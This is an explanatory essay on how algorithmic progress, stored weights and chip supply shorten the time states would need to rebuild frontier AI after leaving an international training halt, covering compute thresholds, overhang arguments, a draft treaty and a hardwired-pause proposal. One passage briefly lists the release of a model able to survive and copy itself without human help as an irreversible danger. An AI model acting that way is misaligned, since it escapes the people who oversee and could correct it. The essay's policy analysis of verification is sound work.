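# How algorithmic progress and stored model weights affect the time needed to rebuild frontier AI after a halt

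## What reconstitution time is and what sets it

Reconstitution time is the time a state would need, after leaving an agreement that limits artificial intelligence (AI), to regain a stated AI capability that it had given up. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training AI models above a certain size, both comply for five years, and then one leaves. During those years, researchers may have found cheaper ways to train the same model, and somebody may have kept a copy of the old one. If so, reconstitution time gets shorter the longer the agreement lasts, even though machines age and engineers find other work. Each side then has a growing reason to fear that the other will leave first.

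The problem is most serious under deep restraint, meaning limits that hold AI development well below what the parties could otherwise build. A country that has gone five years without a large training run may have to recreate both the machines and the teams. Deep restraint differs from a slower pace at the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date), since a company that delays its next model by six weeks has nothing to rebuild.

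As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI, though calls for restraint have grown over the year. In June the AI company Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause under rules everyone could verify, as Geo News (2026) reported. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei considered a full pause harder for governments to agree on than a ban on a few dangerous uses, shared testing or a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei (2026) later called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he asked for laws to slow the work down. Governments have committed to less. The United States and China have agreed on a channel to alert each other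 to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord, under which they are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). AP reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, and that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

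### How a frontier model is made

Rebuilding a frontier model means repeating the steps that produced it, or finding a way around them. A developer first gathers data, mostly text and computer code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the next stage, pretraining, a program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real token, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

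Post-training then turns a model that predicts text into a system people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a proof or a programming job, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and enough chips can run the model. Running it is called inference and does not change the weights.

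The usual measure of computational work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Many proposals for limits use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which an agreement would forbid or monitor a training run.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of data, and inference takes about two operations per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which is modest by the standards of 2026, therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, while 5,000 such chips would need about five weeks. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes only 2 × 10¹⁴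 FLOP, or half a second of one chip's arithmetic. In practice a handful of chips would share the job, because the weights do not fit in one chip's memory. Serving millions of users takes many chips only because many copies of the model run at once.

Training also needs faster connections than running a model does, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange their adjustments to the weights, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could use this difference by allowing, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could still run models efficiently but could not usefully join a large training run. A country could therefore keep the benefits of existing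 AI while giving up much of its ability to train new models.

### Regaining the old frontier and going beyond it

A state that leaves an agreement may want the best systems it had when the agreement began, and it may also want systems that nobody had built by then. If it kept the weights of its best model, it can regain the old frontier by copying them onto enough chips, which likely takes days. Going beyond that frontier takes much longer because it requires preparing for and completing a new training run.

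Which target matters depends on what the agreement took away. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such an agreement might end, assuming that it limits training compute. Finke expects that states could probably keep using systems at least as powerful as today's. They would then still have the old frontier, and if the agreement collapsed, they would race to build more capable systems. States would have to regain the old frontier only if the agreement had also taken existing models out of use.

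Returning to the old frontier may also become less valuable. Finke allows for states outside the agreement that have some ability to develop frontier AI, though much less than the members. If one of them reaches the old frontier during the five years, a member that only recovers its old position will have no lead over that state.

### Five inputs to rebuilding

To rebuild, a state needs chips, buildings to house them, algorithms, know-how, and data, and it can also use any model weights that have survived. A halt in training affects some of these inputs differently from others.

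Chips fail in use, and if chip design continues during the agreement, a chip that was new at the start will be five years behind the current design at the end. Buildings and power connections last much longer. But the total stock of hardware need not shrink. If the agreement permits inference, owners will keep replacing old chips to serve their users, and the departing state may have more and better hardware than it had at the start. It would then only need to repurpose that hardware, unless limits such as the slow outside links had made this difficult.

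Where the data centres are gone, or never existed, construction time matters, and Finke gives the most useful figures, in a discussion of how much notice a state should have to give before withdrawing from the agreement. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement that had been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building facilities for them. The members need enough time to stay ahead. Finke takes the limit to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, and cites build times from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, while the fastest buildout of a frontier facility to date took around four months. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, because with a longer one the members might still be waiting for permission to train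 when the outsider switched on its machines.

Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, took two years.

The four months cover only construction by a state that already has its chips, so they are not an estimate of reconstitution time. A state without chips would have to wait for factories to produce them, and training and post-training would take further time after construction. The recommendation works only if the members have kept data centres of their own. If they had dismantled them, they would start building when the notice ran out, at about the time the outsider finished. Finke warns that build times could fall below four months if it becomes easier to build a data centre at the smallest scale that the agreement restricts.

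Algorithms keep improving during a halt, at least if the agreement doesn't restrict research. Finke states that even a compute limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better algorithms and training data would continue to raise performance. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling every year, by a large factor on most estimates. Anthropic's delay shows the effect on a small scale. In November 2026 the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would recover some of the lost time, as UA.News reported. An agreement that also restricted research might hold algorithms constant, if it could be enforced.

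A team's know-how about large training runs probably fades during a halt. Some of it is tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, and it is lost when people change jobs. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work. They could presumably move back after six weeks with little loss, but that is much less certain after five years. How much a team would forget if it spent those years training small, permitted models is an open question.

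A stored dataset does not degrade during a halt, and storing it costs little compared with training. Its quality can even rise, because a compute limit does not stop anyone from cleaning, sorting or adding to the data.

Stored weights don't change over time. The model in the example above, with two bytes for each weight, would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Frontier models are larger but no harder to copy. This makes an order to delete weights difficult to check, since one hidden copy works as well as the original. A state could also have a copy of a model it didn't train, because weights can be stolen. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of chips to make such theft harder.

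These effects do not simply add up. Some of the work runs in parallel: engineers can prepare code and data during construction, so faster preparation saves no time if construction takes longer anyway. A gradual improvement can also remove a whole stage. For example, a state whose best model once needed 50,000 chips might be allowed to keep 5,000. On the day the agreement begins, it would need 45,000 more to repeat the run in the same time. If better methods have cut the required compute tenfold by the time the agreement ends, the 5,000 chips are enough, and construction no longer adds to the reconstitution time.

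### Rebuilding time against detection and response

An agreement of this kind is stable if no party expects to gain by leaving it, which requires reconstitution time to be longer than the time the other parties need to detect a breach and respond. Suppose a state needs twelve months to rebuild, and its rivals need four months to notice and five to act. They act with three months to spare, and the attempt gains the state little. If rebuilding takes only six months, the state reaches its goal three months before anyone can stop it. Its rivals can make the same calculation, and may leave first as a precaution. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats restraint as rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. A short reconstitution time undermines that confidence even when nobody is cheating.

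When a state withdraws openly, the others don't have to detect anything, and they have the notice period in which to respond. Finke's four-month notice period is short, which lets members react quickly to an outsider but also lets any member move quickly against the rest. A covert project, meaning a secret AI programme that breaches the agreement, gives no notice.

Finke describes ordinary responses, such as sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council. He also describes a more favourable arrangement in which the members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development elsewhere by withholding its key. Withholding a key would work almost at once, but sanctions take much longer to have an effect. Assuming the pessimistic case, Finke expects states to comply mainly to avoid damage to their reputations.

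If the only response is to start rebuilding too, the rule cannot hold between states that can rebuild equally fast. The state that starts first stays ahead by the time it went unnoticed plus the time its rivals took to decide. A project that stayed hidden for a year could open a gap at least as wide as the current one between the United States and China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Finke puts the gap between the two countries at around seven months.

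How long a project could stay hidden depends largely on chips. Anthropic has argued that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Geo News. Because secret data centres may be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, counting them in data centres and installing cameras. Physical inspections could begin immediately where states allow them, but most of the other methods they review need years of development. They also expect a cheating state to spread a large training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

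Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability can shorten the time needed to rebuild. It also lets a state rebuild with half as many chips, which inspectors will likely take longer to notice.

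## The view that limits weaken the longer they last

If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability, an agreement that limits compute gets weaker every year it stays in force. Both opponents and supporters of a halt hold this view. Matthew Barnett used it in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) to argue against a long pause, which he thought only a global police state could keep up for more than a few decades. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier AI. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would likely require some limits on research too.

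### The argument as premises

In its holders' words where possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. Methods keep improving. Peter Barnett calls the historical rate "quite fast" and cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.
2. Methods are information, so they spread and nobody can recall them. Matthew Barnett credits most algorithmic progress to "small-scale endeavors", such as laboratory experiments and papers posted online.
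3. Weights and data do not decay. "The verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem," Peter Barnett writes.
4. A fixed limit therefore permits more capability each year. When a dangerous model fits under the limit, in Peter Barnett's words, "the threshold must be lowered".
5. A breach also costs less each year. Matthew Barnett expects that "at some point it will become very cheap to train advanced AI".

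If all five hold, an agreement can fail even though every party has complied and nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the mechanism behind the last two steps. In its model, hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

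Without limits, the developers that spend the most on compute stay ahead, because the improvements that let others catch up also help them. Under a compute limit, every member that can afford a training run of the maximum permitted size can reach the best legal performance. A violator would then need to exceed the limit by only a modest amount to have the strongest model in the world. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their better models to build defences against weaker ones, but a compute limit would reduce the lead this relies on.

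Peter Barnett distinguishes the problem on monitored chips, where dangerous training may become legal, from the problem on small, unmonitored clusters. In the extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the compute level at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and inspectors cannot reliably find training runs below 10²³ FLOP. The requirement would reach the breaking point in a little over six years if it fell threefold a year, and in less than two years if it fell sixtyfold a year.

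### Byrnes on small-model research

Steven Byrnes holds a more extreme version of this view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects a learning algorithm more like the human brain's to reach superintelligence, and takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. He guesses that training it from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That is roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, or two months' work for ten chips of the kind in the earlier example.

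On this view, progress depends on "researchers playing with toy models, and publishing stuff on arXiv and GitHub". Once somebody has found and developed the method, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years or less. In his view, knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly. He considers rules against such research so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. He finds it hard to imagine governments treating toy-model papers like nuclear secrets, and recalls that American export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop its spread and did not survive a constitutional challenge.

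This view differs from the numbered argument because it doesn't depend on a steady fall in compute requirements. Byrnes has since called the popular account of steady algorithmic progress in language models somewhat misleading. In his view, time matters because each year brings another chance of discovery. If that chance were 5% a year, the chance of a discovery would be about 23% over five years and 64% over twenty. A compute limit would seem to work well until the discovery, then fail almost at once.

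A commenter on Byrnes's post expects a slower transition. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so someone would probably train a very useful system on a huge cluster more than a year before a gaming GPU was enough. In that case, a compute threshold would block the early versions. But under an agreement nobody could legally use the huge cluster, and the method might mature at small scale without the warning that large, expensive successes would have given. It would probably also mature more slowly, because it would attract less money and attention.

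The brain is decent evidence that a far more efficient algorithm is possible, but weak evidence of how soon people will find it. The commenter points out that the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years to develop. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and has little confidence in that range. It is therefore hard to rule out his scenario over a long agreement, or to estimate how likely it is.

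### The overhang argument of 2023

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once limits end. The risk of creating one became a standard objection to pausing in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the world would be about where it had started when the six months ended, except that algorithms and hardware would have advanced.

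In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose estimated that if chip development continued during a pause, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. The estimate extends a trend in which GPU performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of that speedup immediately. Belrose thought a gradual exit would help only partly, and doubted that governments would manage one.

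Matthew Barnett also expected the jump to grow with the length of the pause. He noted that governments would foresee this and might keep extending the pause for fear of ending it. That fear would prolong an agreement if the parties decided together, but it would not restrain a state that wanted the jump for itself.

The main reply is *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, drafted in August 2023. A pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that AI progress needs. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and production, developers would spend less on research and on the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so catching up might take nearly as long as the progress would have taken without a pause.

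A commenter on that essay replied that three new generations of chips during a three-year pause would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much compute. This assumes a fourfold gain every year. At Belrose's rate, it would buy only about 2.3 times as much after three years. The commenter argued more convincingly that a pause would most likely cap only the largest training runs while other research went on, and that hobbyists were already doing much of the work of making models run faster.

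AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models, in which a leading developer that resumes larger runs either catches up to where it would have been or continues at the old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause would also reduce the revenue, talent and data that AI products bring in. A jump would happen only if the limits ended suddenly or someone evaded them.

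Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, found no examples. This is weak evidence against a jump because, as AI Impacts suspects, a pause in AI may have no close historical parallels. A commenter on Heninger's post compared AI limits to the naval treaties between the world wars. The United States got better performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaties. These limits eroded while they were still in force, which is closer to the five premises than to a sudden jump at the end.

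The reply to the overhang argument is fairly convincing for a broad halt that cuts investment across the industry. It is less convincing for an agreement that permits inference, because demand for chips to run existing models would continue. It also addresses the concern about falling compute requirements only if algorithmic research shrinks too.

### Threshold, secrecy and collapse

Arguments about overhang often fail to separate three claims: that a fixed threshold becomes less effective, that secret rebuilding takes fewer resources, and that an agreement would collapse more abruptly. Any one of these can be true without the others.

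Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP in a world whose chips could support a single run of 10²⁶, a hundred times larger. Inspectors monitor every chip, nobody makes new ones, and better methods make all training ten times more efficient. A permitted run now achieves what used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold limits capabilities less than it did. A secret project is no easier, because it has no chips. A collapse of the limits would also be no more abrupt, since an unrestricted run would still be a hundred times larger than a permitted one. This assumes that the new methods help large and small runs equally.

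Suppose instead that methods stop improving and the monitored data centres stay the same size, but gaming chips outside the monitoring system get cheaper. A secret project then costs less each year. The capability permitted under the threshold doesn't grow, and neither does the jump that the large data centres would allow if the agreement failed.

An agreement can also become more dangerous to end while it is working well. Even if methods don't improve and inspectors monitor every chip, the largest possible training run might grow to 10²⁷ FLOP as companies add chips to serve users. If the limit were then lifted, developers could train with a thousand times the permitted compute, compared with a hundred times at the start. Belrose described this situation.

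Lowering the compute threshold to offset better methods widens the gap between permitted and unrestricted training runs. If methods improve tenfold and the parties lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, permitted capability stays constant, but an unrestricted run on the original chips is now a thousand times larger than a permitted one. Leaving the threshold alone would avoid this but would let everyone approach the old frontier legally. Parties that want to maintain deep restraint would presumably lower the threshold, and would then have more to fear from a sudden end to the limits.

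### Critics who reject the nuclear treaty model

Some critics expect limits on AI to fail for reasons unrelated to how long they last. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) argues against copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By its count, there were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits the restraint of most US allies to American protection, and argues that Washington cannot offer a comparable guarantee for AI. It also reports that Chinese hackers have already attacked Taiwanese government websites with a system built on an open-weight model, which anyone may download. In its view, no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker.

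Almost none of the Free Beacon's case depends on algorithmic progress, although its point about open-weight models does depend on weights staying usable. If the Free Beacon is right, an agreement is weak from the day it begins, and there is little reason to think a ten-year agreement is weaker in its last year than in its first. The nuclear record is also weaker evidence against agreements than it sounds. Only four more states have acquired nuclear weapons in over fifty years, and an AI agreement that failed as rarely would probably count as a success.

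Matthew Barnett's case against a long pause rests on countries' incentives to defect and the falling cost of training AI. He compares countries that might defect to tax havens, which persist because they profit from rules that other governments dislike, and he expects the profit from AI to be much larger. That argument would hold even if training methods stopped improving, but his prediction of a police state depends on further improvement. Starting from an estimate of the computation in a human brain, he suggests that about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023, could eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Governments don't need a police state to watch a few data centres, but they might need one to watch everyone with that much money.

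Algorithmic progress does matter when chip counts are used to estimate how long rebuilding AI would take. *AI breakout time* applies to AI the nuclear term for the time a state needs to produce enough material for a bomb. It notes that AI progress is nonlinear, while a pound of enriched uranium is always a pound of enriched uranium. Inspectors can convert a uranium total into a breakout time, but an estimate based on a chip count goes out of date whenever someone finds a better way to use the chips.

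### The factual questions

Whether limits really weaken with time depends on several questions of fact:

- How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall, and would it keep falling at that rate if nobody could do large training runs? If researchers need large runs to find or test improvements, a compute limit would slow the progress that is supposed to undermine it.
- How much research would continue, and would people still publish it? The reply to the overhang argument works only if money and talent really leave the field.
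- Is there a much more efficient algorithm within reach of small experiments? If so, Byrnes could be right even if measured progress had been slow.
- Do old weights and data help a state build something stronger, or only recover what it had?
- Does the know-how for large runs fade fast enough to offset better methods?
- Can inspectors improve as fast as the necessary clusters shrink? AI Impacts expects monitoring to get harder by default as the world's total compute grows, but allows that the techniques may improve too. Peter Barnett warns that nobody currently knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments might learn the answer only after their limits had stopped working.

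## The view that limits can last if they also cover research or chips

Some people accept that better methods erode a compute threshold but still think limits on AI could last ten years or more. One group would restrict the research that produces better methods. Another would leave most research alone and restrict the chips needed to apply it.

### A draft agreement that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full treaty text. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

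The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, presumably because such training builds on the compute already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train its equal with the methods of that time. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could legally train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months.

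The draft allows small clusters outside the monitoring system, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speed assumed earlier, such a cluster would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to be worth trying. If training methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about a week.

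Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because of this steady improvement, but they also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The parties would at least get some warning from steady progress that their thresholds were too high, but they might get none from a jump. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less compute from the start, as Byrnes expects.

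The parties could lower the thresholds at any time, and Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses. They don't rely on lowering the thresholds indefinitely, though, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Who decides what research to restrict

The draft restricts research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It broadly defines the methods used to create frontier models to include model designs, training algorithms, the selection and generation of data, and ways to spread training across many chips. The definition leaves out methods that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompting. This could be a gap, because Scher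 and colleagues count a much better use of inference among the innovations that would endanger the agreement.

A Coalition Technical Body would keep a whitelist of the only techniques that monitored training runs could use. It could also revise the list of dangerous activities. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could adopt its own changes only by consensus.

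The vetoes would probably make the agreement easier to sign, but they are a problem for a rule that has to get stricter over time. If a new method makes 10²⁴ FLOP too high a limit, and the United States wants to lower it but China does not, the limit stays where it is. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the limit will fall by a set factor each year unless both vote to stop it.

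Scher and colleagues do not say when the agreement should end. The conditions they suggest for lifting the limits include many years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Nobody knows how long it would take to meet these conditions. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

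Scher and colleagues' draft lets existing chips keep running, so a state that openly broke the agreement might need little time to rebuild. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that supply them. They kept the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they count on verification and enforcement to stop a violator. The draft's limits on research would help keep reconstitution time from shrinking, but it could be short from the first day.

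### Barnett on which losses are permanent

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, takes it as his model and describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to use anything like it. They fall into four groups: governments could lose track of the hardware, training thresholds could stop working, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics could turn against restraint.

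Barnett rates five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms, including methods that make a model more capable by running it for longer. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help. He doesn't give this rating to any failure in tracking or monitoring hardware. He thinks governments would find it difficult to recover chips that had spread widely, but not as difficult as recalling an algorithm.

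Barnett also sets out which developments could cause others. He considers a refusal by states to accept international verification reversible, but it could cause research restrictions to fail, which could allow the algorithmic progress that is almost impossible to reverse. On this account, a diplomatic quarrel that kept inspectors out for two years could permanently weaken the agreement, even if the parties then let them back in. These ratings are Barnett's judgement and aren't derived from data.

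His claim that restraint for more than a few months would likely need some limits on research depends heavily on the rate of progress. The range he cites runs from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 at the slow end and nearly 8 at the fast end. Parties to an agreement could offset a factor of 1.7 by lowering their threshold, and could probably do so several times before inspectors had to look for very small clusters. "A few months" therefore seems too pessimistic if progress is slow, but about right if it is fast.

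### Defining and verifying a research ban

The obvious objection to a research ban is that nobody could define it clearly or check that others were complying. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but a researcher may need only a few chips or a whiteboard. Someone working legally on a narrow model might also discover a technique that improves general ones.

Barnett concedes that researchers might move to states that refuse to cooperate. He also concedes that a government that bars inspectors from its military data centres may bar them from its classified research, and then it could not reassure its rivals even if it had no secret AI programme.

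Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Barnett adds that a state would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar techniques in the medium-sized training runs that the draft allows, since these would be evidence of forbidden research. Such inspections would catch only people who used their discoveries where inspectors could see them. A state that expected to leave the agreement could hold back its discoveries until then.

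AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes much closer inspection, with American and Chinese inspectors working inside the leading AI companies. They would be allowed to read internal messages, work logs and code, and to see data on how the companies use their chips. The article argues that they could probably verify quite specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. That seems plausible for known companies, but inspections would do little about Byrnes's researchers with toy models or a laboratory that a government had never declared.

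AI systems that can do research make restrictions on research harder to enforce. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), if monitored chips run a model capable of restricted research, classifiers would need to check every user request and every output. Inference takes few chips, so this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It also could not rule out a state developing methods in one secret data centre and using them in another. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate their work. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues want an agreement in place before such systems exist.

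A research ban would probably do more to slow open work than to stop a secret state programme. Researchers at companies and universities build on one another's results, and most would presumably obey the ban. Without that exchange, a state programme would have to make its own discoveries, which might slow it too. A ban could therefore make an agreement last longer even if some cheating went undetected.

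### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. During the pause, which would last about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. These chips would restrict the operations that training requires, and manufacturers could design them to run only models that had passed safety standards.

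Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen add in a Mint article that the older chips would be phased out once factories were making enough of the new ones. Krueger (2026) likewise argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

An extreme form of inference-only chip already exists. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto startup Taalas, describes a chip with the weights of a small Meta model permanently built into its circuits. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though nobody has published an independent test. The chip can run only that model, but it has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Users could therefore modify the model a little if they had other chips to train adapters on.

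The Taalas chip holds a model with eight billion weights. At that capacity, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips, and its owner would have to replace them all to switch to a new model. Companies have little reason to buy such chips while better models come out every few months. Fithian and his co-authors expect the chips to become more attractive during a pause, because the approved models would stay current for longer.

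The proposal depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it gets their mirrors from a single German supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the fast memory these chips use. They think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. Fithian says that China has come closest to a complete domestic supply chain but still needs foreign components. The proposal also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so.

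The main advantage for reconstitution time is that adding hardware would no longer speed up rebuilding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during an ordinary pause, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner even if both sides have otherwise complied. If the new chips cannot train models, adding more of them does not have this effect. Once the old chips were gone, a state that left the agreement would have to get training chips made, perhaps with help from foreign suppliers, before it could build a cluster and start training. This might not take very long, because the factories would still be running and the old chip designs could be stored on a hard drive. Rebuilding would therefore probably take less than the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect if the whole supply chain were gone.

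The early years would be the most dangerous, because the old chips would still be in use. Fithian expects governments to find most of them through sales records and tax returns, since companies that don't report expensive equipment lose large deductions. This argument is fairly convincing for companies but much less so for a government that supplies its own secret programme. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

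Fithian also thinks the scale of frontier training would make it very hard to disguise as another use of the chips. Training GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's current frontier models, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The online post *we need a hardware moratorium now* is less confident, calling data centres easy to hide and chip factories hard to hide. This is a reason to control the factories even if Fithian is too optimistic about the data centres.

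### What a ten-year pause would require

One objection is that a limit on chips does not stop algorithms from improving. Fithian and his co-authors accept this, writing in Mint that a pause could last perhaps ten years or longer, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve.

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a pause would become unenforceable. If inspectors could reliably detect secret training runs on more than 100 chips but nothing smaller, a run that now takes 100,000 chips would escape detection once the compute it required fell a thousandfold, as in the earlier example. The table assumes the same kind of chip and the same training time.

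| Yearly fall in required compute | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 2-fold | 10 years |
| 1.6-fold | 15 years |
| 1.26-fold | 30 years |

At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the pause would last well under ten years. This estimate is slightly unfair to the proposal, which allows models like Astra to stay in use and aims to prevent stronger ones. A training run ten times as large would take about two years longer to shrink to 100 chips at that rate. Even then, the pause would not last ten years unless it slowed algorithmic progress or inspectors learned to find very small clusters. A shortage of training chips might well slow research, but by how much is uncertain.

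Koopmanschap and Barten say control over factories would not suddenly fail at any particular cluster size. But as a project needed fewer chips, stealing them in transit or buying them outside the agreement would become easier. A country that once had to divert 100,000 chips might eventually need to divert only a few crates.

Fithian and his co-authors also argue that the two governments would be in a repeated game, in which a state that cheats may lose more from the collapse of the agreement than it gains at first. This is a good reason to comply if the gains from cheating are temporary, but not for a government that believes a single secret success would put it permanently ahead.

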